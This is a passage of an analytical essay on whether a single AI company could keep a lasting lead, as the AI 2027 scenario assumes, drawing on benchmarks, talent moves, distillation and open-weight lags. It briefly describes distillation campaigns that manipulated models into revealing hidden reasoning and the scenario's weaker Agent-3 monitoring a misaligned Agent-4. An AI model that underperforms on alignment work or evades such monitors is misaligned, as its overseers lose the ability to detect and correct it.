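A company can also raise its model's score by letting the model work for longer. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, but each task took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54, and the model produced almost four times as much text as the typical competitor. Part of its lead may therefore come from higher spending, which a rival could match without a better model.

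Saturation is a bigger problem for the conclusion that the race is close. If two models both get nearly everything right on a test, their scores will be similar even if one is much better at harder work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Some tests are not yet saturated. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

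### Models the public has not seen

The leading company's advantage in the scenario depends on models it hasn't released, so release dates can't show it. For example, OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it almost four months later, on April 16, 2025. No other company's public model matched it until July. If the December version was as good as the released one, OpenAI's lead was more than six and a half months from the announcement, well inside the scenario's range. AI 2027 came out two weeks before o3's release, when its assumption of one dominant company was easier to defend than it is now.

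That count favors OpenAI, since xAI presumably also had Grok 4 for some time before releasing it. Withholding models changes the apparent gap between two companies only if one holds its models back for longer than the other. If all companies wait three months, their public records are all three months out of date and the gaps stay the same.

All three leading companies had something unreleased in 2026. Epoch's data include an "AI co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind described in May without releasing it. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* calls Fable 5 the first publicly available model of Anthropic's Mythos class, a tier above its Opus models. Early in November, a research system built on another unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008, as Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks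 a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 within days of that report and reserved Mythos 5.2 for vetted groups. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, describes Mythos 5.2 as the same model without the safeguards, so in that case the public version differed more in what it was permitted to do than in what it could do.

None of these cases shows when a company began using the model internally, so they don't establish how long the usual delay is or whether Google waits longer than Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, shows that internal models still matter. Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one jump, at Mythos, but that pattern no longer fits when its internal models are included.

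There are reasons to expect short delays before release. Harms argued that laboratories have to release models to attract talent and investors, and saw no reason for that to change in 2027. Lifland told AXRP that a closer race would probably shrink the gap between internal and public models, which in AI 2027 is often at least a few months. By the same reasoning, a company that broke away would be under less pressure to release its models, and its lead would disappear from public scores just as it became important.

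With a typical public wait of just under two months, the leader would have to withhold its models about five or six weeks longer than its closest rival to have a true lead of three months, the low end of the scenario's range. That is quite possible. A lead of nine months, the high end, looks doubtful because the leader would have to withhold its models more than seven months longer than its rival, nearly twice the whole delay before o3's release.

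### Whether a lead would come back

Before Lifland conceded in August 2026 that a close race had become more likely, another reply from the scenario's team had made a similar concession. Responding to Harms's critique, the writer accepted that the race was closer than they had realised and counted this against AI 2027, but still considered a single leader a reasonable guess. They argued that the companies were level because OpenAI had faltered, and that in a few years regression to the mean would restore one company's lead of a couple of months.

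Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusual results to be followed by more ordinary ones. It would predict a wider gap between the companies only if the average gap had stayed the same and today's small gap were unusual. The record suggests that GPT-4's year on top was the exception instead. Lifland credits OpenAI's early lead to a head start in computing power, but that head start is gone, so there is no obvious reason for the lead to return. The race was close because the other companies had improved. OpenAI still held the top score on Epoch's index, alone or jointly, for all but three weeks between April 2025 and June 2026.

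If the companies' positions scatter around a common average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months, the expected distance between first and second is 3.4 months with two companies, 2.5 months with three, and 2 months with five. Chance alone can therefore produce a lead of a couple of months, which is about the size of the lead in the public record. However, chance doesn't keep the same company in front, and the lead it produces shrinks as more strong competitors join.

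A lead that arises by chance may be enough for a modified AI 2027, in which some company is a month or two ahead when research speeds up and it doesn't much matter which. But chance can't produce a leader that everybody can identify two years in advance and that the government has had time to back.

### Evidence that one company is speeding up

If compounding has begun, it should first appear as faster progress inside a company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on computing power, staffing, the use of AI and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most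 informative.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main published figure, which comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

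In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate adds 0.9 to that rate, and four fifths of the addition is about 0.7, which gives 1.7. They calculate that this is five months ahead of AI 2027. The result surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

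All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolations of recent trends mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives an earlier median of February 2027 because it lets automation speed up further automation. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

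This supports the scenario's claim about acceleration much more than its claim about a single leader. METR examined one company, and nobody has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

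Catching up may also explain part of Anthropic's faster progress. At the end of September 2025, its best public model scored three points below OpenAI's on Epoch's index, and by November 2026 the two were level. But OpenAI gained more than 20 points in those months too, well above the earlier pace of 14 a year, so whatever is speeding up Anthropic seems to be speeding up its main rival as well.

The speed-up is also still too small to turn a short lead into a large one. At 1.7 times the old pace, a two-month lead equals about three and a half months of progress at the old pace, compared with years in the scenario's autumn of 2027.

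The redactions are a better sign of an advantage than the scores. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." If so, Anthropic knows useful things that its competitors don't, and its lead depends partly on how long it can keep them secret.

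## How techniques reach competitors

Max Harms doubts that AI companies can keep their discoveries to themselves for long. In a review of AI 2027 for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Harms expects "slipstream effects" to keep followers close. Just as a cyclist riding close behind another meets less air resistance, an AI company close behind the leader benefits when the leader's employees change jobs, chat at parties or publish their results, and when spies get inside. Harms points out that OpenAI once had a clear lead and had lost it by April 2025, and thinks later leaders will lose theirs too.

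A response to the scenario, signed Gatlen, makes a similar case and adds that rivals would have access to the models OpenBrain releases. Gatlen also argues that top researchers are scarce and take time to settle in, so a rich company can't expand its research staff as fast as its budget. That should keep the companies close together, at least until superintelligence.

Gatlen also finds an inconsistency in AI 2027. If a lead of a few months is enough to remove Anthropic and Google DeepMind from the story, it is odd that DeepCent remains a serious competitor. AI 2027 explains this mostly by theft, since DeepCent steals Agent-2 and many other secrets. The scenario therefore assumes that a follower can stay competitive if enough knowledge reaches it. It differs from Harms and Gatlen on how much would reach the American rivals, who don't steal anything.

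### People who change employer

Researchers who leave take what they remember with them, including which experiments failed and which ideas deserve a large share of the computing power. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the development of Google's Gemini models, announced on June 17, 2026, that he was moving to OpenAI. Less than two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him and his team back from a startup, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI put him in charge of research on model architecture, according to *Washington Gatekept a Model Release. Google Lost a Nobel Laureate* (Chen, 2026), so he will be working on problems where knowledge of Gemini is most useful.

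Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) covers two more moves from that summer. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, went to Anthropic. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that drives the AI 2027 scenario.

Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to data from the firm Zeki published by Fortune (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired over the previous two years were still there, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. Those figures suggest that between 1% and 3% of recent recruits leave each month, though not all of them join a rival.

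Harms's argument depends on people leaving the leading company for its followers, as they did in 2025. OpenAI was ahead for most of that year, and its engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic caught up in 2026. The timing fits Harms's argument but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic was also making its own discoveries.

Now that Anthropic leads, the same movement of staff between companies hurts its rivals. In 2025 it hired 22 people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. If researchers prefer to work for the leading company, their moves could widen its lead, and the scarcity of talent that Gatlen describes would make this worse for the other companies.

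Companies try to keep their staff with very high pay and strict noncompete agreements. But California law voids most noncompetes, and OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. Companies there can still require employees to keep secrets, though Harms thinks such agreements are only partly effective. A company would probably struggle to prove that a former employee's good judgement came from its failed experiments.

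### Papers, talk and public releases

A published paper reaches every competitor on the same day. In 2017, Shazeer and seven colleagues at Google published the Transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, and Google's rivals built their own models on it. A company can close this channel by publishing less.

Companies find it harder to hide that a technique works than to hide how it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of its o1 model, which reasoned at length before it answered. Frank Landymore reported on the news site Futurism that OpenAI hid the reasoning and threatened to ban users who tried to uncover it. Competitors could still see that long reasoning worked, so they knew where to focus their own efforts. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

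Informal talk also tends to reveal that a project exists, sometimes before its release. Rumours about Strawberry circulated for months, and Harms expects the scenario's Agent-2 to be a similar open secret. Nobody can measure how often people pass on a working method at parties. A company can reduce the risk by separating its teams, so that fewer people know the whole method. Harms doubts that this would last without a big change in Silicon Valley's culture, because employees and chief executives love to talk about their successes.

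Competitors sometimes catch up too quickly for any of these explanations to apply. OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.2 within about a week, which is too little time to learn from that model and train another. Secrecy can't stop this kind of parallel progress, which would keep followers close even if nothing leaked.

### Training on a rival's model

Distillation lets a competitor gain abilities from a stronger model without learning how that model was built. The competitor can train its own model on the stronger model's answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work or to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

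The most detailed account by a company is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026. Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

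In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) jointly published a broader warning that names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. Moonshot, for example, used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, so Moonshot used it within three months of its release. The agencies believe distillation makes development significantly faster, but they don't estimate how many months it saves.

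One weakness of the advisory is that it lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that China rejected the accusations as lacking any factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. The agencies also claim that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on American models' outputs. If they are right, the o1 example is more complicated, because DeepSeek would have done more than notice that long reasoning worked.

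American companies distil one another's models too. On April 30, 2026, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). He added that AI companies generally do this to each other, according to TechRound. xAI's Grok model from that month was nevertheless still more than eight months behind. Just Security, a law and policy journal, treats how much ability distillation transfers as an open question, and xAI's position is a reason to doubt that distillation can replace a company's own research.

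A follower can also use the leader's model in its own work. The US agencies found that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its own software. In the scenario's terms, this directly raises the follower's research progress multiplier, but only for as long as the leader sells access.

Defences improved quickly in the second half of 2026. On September 30, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The earliest activity it found dated from the first week of July. The operators had manipulated the models into reproducing their reasoning, without breaking into anything.

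In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described several layers of protection against distillation. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also trained student models on coding and security tasks, and those that saw exact reasoning did better than those that saw only summaries. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it, because customers still have to receive answers.

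A company that can't query a model itself can still buy conversations that other people have had with it, which is much harder to block, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now coordinate through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to improve detection of distillation, according to an analysis from Fudan University. The closest American rivals are therefore helping one another keep the companies behind them from catching up.

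Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that ending distillation and closing loopholes in chip export controls could secure a 12-to-24-month American lead over China. It puts the lead in May 2026 at several months or more. If both estimates are right, distillation and smuggled or rented chips explain much of why Chinese companies are so close behind. But the paper doesn't estimate the two effects separately, and Anthropic would benefit from both policies.

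### Shared suppliers

AI companies also buy chips from the same suppliers. Anthropic notes that Google and Amazon are increasing production of their own chips to meet demand from American AI companies. Nvidia sells to nearly everyone. When a supplier makes a better chip, all its customers can improve at about the same time, so the leading company isn't the only one to benefit.

Some suppliers are also rivals. Anthropic has agreed to use computing power from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. A cloud provider can see roughly how much capacity a customer is using and when, though it doesn't automatically learn the customer's training methods. Firms that write training data for several AI companies may learn what each one is trying to improve. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this information reaches competitors.

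A company can rely less on the shared hardware supply by designing its own chips. Chen reports that OpenAI and the chip designer Broadcom unveiled a chip called Jalapeño in June 2026, after nine months of design. The chip is meant to run finished models cheaply, so it affects OpenAI's costs more than its training methods.

### How leaks limit the gap

A simple model can illustrate how much all these channels would matter. Suppose G is the gap between two companies, measured in months of research without AI help. Every month it grows by the difference between their multipliers, and leaks remove a share of it, k:

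monthly change in G = (leader's multiplier − follower's multiplier) − k × G

The gap stops growing when the two parts are equal, which happens when G equals the difference between the multipliers divided by k. AI 2027 doesn't give multipliers for the American rivals, so the table uses the scenario's August 2027 figures of 25 for OpenBrain and 10 for DeepCent. The table also treats the leak as continuous.

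| k | Time for half of an advantage to leak | Gap settles at | Calendar lead at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 weeks | 15 months of ordinary progress | 18 days |
| 0.5 | 6 weeks | 30 months | 5 weeks |
| 0.25 | 12 weeks | 60 months | 10 weeks |
| 0.1 | 7 months | 150 months | 6 months |

Once the gap stops changing, the follower progresses as fast as the leader. If k is 0.25, the follower gains 10 months of progress every month from its own research and another 15 from leaks. DeepCent's two-month lag in the scenario would require a high leakage rate, with k at about 0.3, if the multipliers held steady.

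The multipliers rise during AI 2027, which helps the leader. If both rise tenfold while k stays the same, the gap eventually grows tenfold too. Leaks would have to speed up as much as research does to keep the gap constant. Kokotajlo's 2019 point that leaks depend on people, who don't speed up, is convincing for job changes and conversations, but less so for distillation. Software can query a new model as soon as it comes out, and AI can help design the queries and train on the results.

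The small gaps in today's public scores aren't enough to estimate k, because two companies with equal multipliers would end up level even if leaks were very slow. For a better estimate, researchers would need to list important techniques and find out when the leader first used each one, when a follower did, and whether the follower copied it or discovered it independently. k would be about 0.23 if half of the copied techniques arrived within three months, and about 0.7 if half arrived within one month. The companies have most of these dates, and METR's work inside Anthropic suggests that an outsider could collect them if several companies agreed.

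OpenAI's new defences may provide a rougher test of how much extracted reasoning helps competitors. If the defences work as well in practice as in OpenAI's tests, companies that depended on extracted reasoning should fall further behind over the next few model generations. If those companies keep pace, either the reasoning mattered less than OpenAI believes or they have found another way to get it.

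### Whether secrecy can close the channels

Nearly all this evidence comes from a period when the leading companies were selling their best models. In the scenario, OpenBrain stops selling its best models in January 2027, so rivals can't distil them, use them for research or learn from their release what is possible. OpenBrain also separates its teams, so a departing employee knows only part of the work, and its contract with the Defense Department brings stricter security. Most of the channels close just as OpenBrain's multiplier is rising from 3 towards 50.

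Staff who did leave would be less useful to a rival. At a multiplier of 25, someone who spent three months between jobs would arrive with knowledge more than six years out of date, measured in ordinary research. Thousands of AI researchers would also be making discoveries faster than any employee could follow or remember them. In the simple model, this means that k falls as the multipliers rise. If k fell from 0.5 to 0.1 with multipliers of 25 and 10, the gap would approach 150 months instead of 30. This is a good answer to Harms because it explains why leaks that kept companies level in 2025 might not do so in 2027.

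The weak point in the argument for a lasting lead is its assumption that a follower needs most of what the leader has found. A few discoveries may account for most of the speed-up, and those are the ones people talk about. In AI 2027, many of OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets are still simple enough in May 2027 to pass on in conversation. Rivals would also continue to make some of the same discoveries independently a few months later, because they would have automated researchers of their own.

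Companies became more secretive in 2026. In April Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. In June the US government stopped it from offering Mythos and Fable 5 to people who weren't US nationals (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Later that month OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved partners, according to Chen. After that, OpenAI introduced protections for hidden reasoning, and Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

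These restrictions fall well short of OpenBrain's. Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public about two months after Mythos Preview. By November customers could buy both leading models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The US government was mainly concerned about foreign users and cyberattacks, so its measures weren't designed to protect one American company's methods from another. Senior researchers moved between the leading companies throughout the summer.

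So far this fits Harms's view that companies need to release models to attract staff and investors. Gatlen also thought companies would be open about what their models could do even when they didn't release them. Secrecy annoys customers too. O'Shei objects to hiding a model's reasoning because the reasoning often shows the first sign that an autonomous system is going wrong, and businesses need to see it in time to step in.

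Those pressures would weaken if a company gained more by using its best model for research than by selling it. With AI speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, selling still makes sense, particularly since the revenue pays for more computing power. At a factor of 10 or 25, a company with enough money might keep its best model to itself, and its rivals would lose access to it when they needed it most.

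## How close open-weight models come, and whether that would matter

Critics who doubt that one company could stay far ahead often cite DeepSeek's R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 less than seven weeks after o1's full release in December 2024. According to the summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 also cost about one-thirtieth as much.

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue, in a footnote in the text Manuel reposted, that the gap was wider than the release dates suggest. OpenAI's release of the o1 preview four months before R1 supports their argument.

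The gap between open and closed models was also at its smallest around R1's release, according to *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. Generalising from R1 would therefore understate the gap at other times.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI measures the lag for each date by taking the best open-weight model available and finding the most recent time when the best model of any kind wasn't clearly better. To judge this, it resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every score. If the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch AI treats it as having caught up.

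By this method, open models were four months behind on average between January and late May 2026. The test is generous, because an open model that loses 19 comparisons out of 20 still counts as level. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds longer lags, partly because some of its tests are private. Its method resembles that of Epoch's index, but it gives equal weight to each of five fields, from mathematics to hacking. In May 2026, CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-5.5, had more than twelve times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

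Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on hacking alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

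*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) converted Artificial Analysis's scores into a lag in months by finding the first closed model that did at least as well as each open one. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) added a comparison for a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Date | Measured by | Open model | Level with | Lag |
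|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | average since 2023 | best model of the time | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | average since January | best model of the time | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI (hacking) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.5 | 4 to 7 months |
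| October 2026 | Epoch AI (hacking) | GLM-5.3 | best closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | AISI (hacking) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

These figures show no clear trend. Epoch's average gap rose by a month while AISI's estimate for hacking fell, and AISI now thinks the hacking gap has stayed roughly the same since July. The choice of test matters more than the date, since estimates of how far GLM-5.2 alone is behind range from about three to seven months across tests.

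The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Five months of progress amounted to about six points on Epoch's index at the pace between April 2025 and April 2026, and about nine points at the faster pace that followed.

### The strongest open models of late 2026

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in early November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, in which tests with private questions or answers count for 60% of the score. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leading model grew from 3 points to 12, and Kimi fell 11 points behind Astra.

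| Model | Company | Weights | Score on the new index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Anthropic | closed | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | open since early November | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | open | 32 |

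杨 (2026) reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that before Moonshot published Kimi's weights, the best open-weight models scored 32 on the index, while Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36. Kimi narrowed the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading model from 26 points to 12. Five days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and the gap widened to 19.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also came first among open models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, according to 凤凰网科技's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜* (2026). Agent Arena ranks models by how well they perform long tasks for real users.

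### Why the real lag is probably longer

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models, not eight. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one of CAISI's public mathematics tests. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench it scored 42% to Opus 4.8's 61%. *How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

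Tuning doesn't fully explain these results. The new Intelligence Index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so some of the jump from 3 points to 12 may reflect open models' real weakness at those tasks. Open models also don't always do worse on private tests. On FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code by whether a project's maintainers would accept it, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, slightly ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

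Long tasks matter most for AI 2027, because the scenario depends on AIs that carry out research projects by themselves. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind. AISI also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't optimise its setup for them.

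Some open models also depend on the closed models they are trying to match. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5, as American agencies say, the lag is short partly because Anthropic sells access to its models. Nobody has measured how far behind Moonshot would be without that access.

Finally, all these comparisons use models that the companies have released or shown to testers. The delays before o3 and Fable 5 reached the public suggest adding two to four months to account for withheld models. Combined with the lag on private tests, that would put open-weight models roughly 10 to 14 months behind the best existing model.

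### Alexander's argument with the measured lag

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that open models hardly matter to the outcome. He expects the leading companies to stay a year or two ahead of the best open models. The scenario's intelligence explosion also lasts only a year or two, so when the leaders' AIs pass human level, open models will be only somewhat better than the best AIs of spring 2025 and won't be able to act as a check on superintelligence.

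His estimate of the lag looks too high for public models. By April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, above the 147.3 of o3, which had led the index a year earlier. In AI 2027, an open-weight model matches Agent-0 in early 2026, a few months after OpenBrain had it. A lag of one year, but not two, is defensible if he meant to include models that companies have not released.

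The table applies different lags to the scenario, in which OpenBrain has superintelligence in December 2027. It assumes that the lag stays constant.

| Lag of open models | Best open model in December 2027 | Its speed-up of research | Open superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | like Agent-3 in August 2027 | 25 times | April 2028 |
| 8 months | like Agent-3 in April 2027 | about 5 times | August 2028 |
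| 12 months | like Agent-1 in late 2026 | 2 times | December 2028 |
| 24 months | like early Agent-1 | about 1.5 times | December 2029 |

Alexander's conclusion holds in December 2027 even with a lag of four months. In the scenario, OpenBrain uses copies of Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4, which is much smarter than they are. An open model like Agent-3 would face an AI even smarter than Agent-4. The shorter lag makes the open model much better, but not good enough to match the leader.

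In every row of the last column, including the row for his own upper estimate, open-weight superintelligence arrives before 2030 unless someone stops the developers or the lag grows. This raises the same problem for him as the American rivals do in the Race ending.

The gap between open-weight models and the leader's might well grow. Alexander expects companies to release few new models during the explosion because they would rather use their resources to go faster. Open developers, like the leader's American rivals, would then be unable to draw on its newest models. This is a better argument than the one about a year or two, and it would hold even if open models were only three months behind today.

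It also depends on a fast intelligence explosion. If the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes five years instead of nine months, developers who are eight months behind will have human-level systems of their own for most of that time.

### What people could do with an open model

A developer that wants to race for superintelligence needs far more than weights, including computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand overwhelmed its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers within three days. Publishing the weights helps the model spread because other companies can run it on their own hardware, but it doesn't give Moonshot more chips for its own experiments.

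Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, and running the model would take additional memory. A university or a small company could afford that hardware. But in AI 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run about 200,000 copies of Agent-3, each running at 30 times human thinking speed. Someone who downloaded an equally good model and ran a few dozen copies would get almost none of OpenBrain's research speed-up, even though each copy would be as capable a researcher. An open model nearly as good as the leader's would therefore threaten the leader only if its owner, or someone else who used it, had a very large datacenter.

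Open weights could keep several companies from falling too far behind the leader, though they wouldn't put any of them ahead. If open models are six months behind the leader, a company that trails by more than eight months, as xAI did in April 2026, can download one, train it further and use it in its own research. It wouldn't need to repeat the original training, but it would still need plenty of computing power to improve on the result. The best American companies would gain much less, because they are already ahead of anything they could download.

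Defenders and outside researchers need the least computing power. An organisation can run an open model privately, adapt it to its own systems and keep using it after the developer has moved on to newer models. AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. Testing is also cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

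Open models are of limited use for scrutinizing OpenBrain, and cheaper computing won't change that. Researchers who examine GLM-5.2 learn about that model and perhaps about large models in general, but not whether a different model inside OpenBrain is misaligned. In the scenario, the weaker Agent-3 helps catch Agent-4 by finding that adding noise to Agent-4 improves some of its alignment work. Agent-3 can do this because OpenBrain lets it test Agent-4 directly, which an equally capable open model on somebody else's computers couldn't do.

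### Hacking and the pressure to stop open releases

Alexander also predicted that hacking would be the first AI capability to frighten governments, and that companies such as Meta and DeepSeek would come under pressure to hold back open models until they were sure nobody could adapt them for hacking. No developer can currently promise that, because anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, and nobody can recall released copies.

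He was right about hacking, but so far governments have put more pressure on closed American models. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. A month later, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for hacking risk reportedly leaves out open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

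American and British officials tested Kimi K3 just before Moonshot was due to publish its weights, and released the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The results were somewhat reassuring in July, because Kimi scored 32.2% overall while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

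In October, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. By December, AISI had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither model completed the hardest one. Within six months of the American restrictions on Mythos, anyone with enough chips could run a model with similar hacking ability, and no government can withdraw it.

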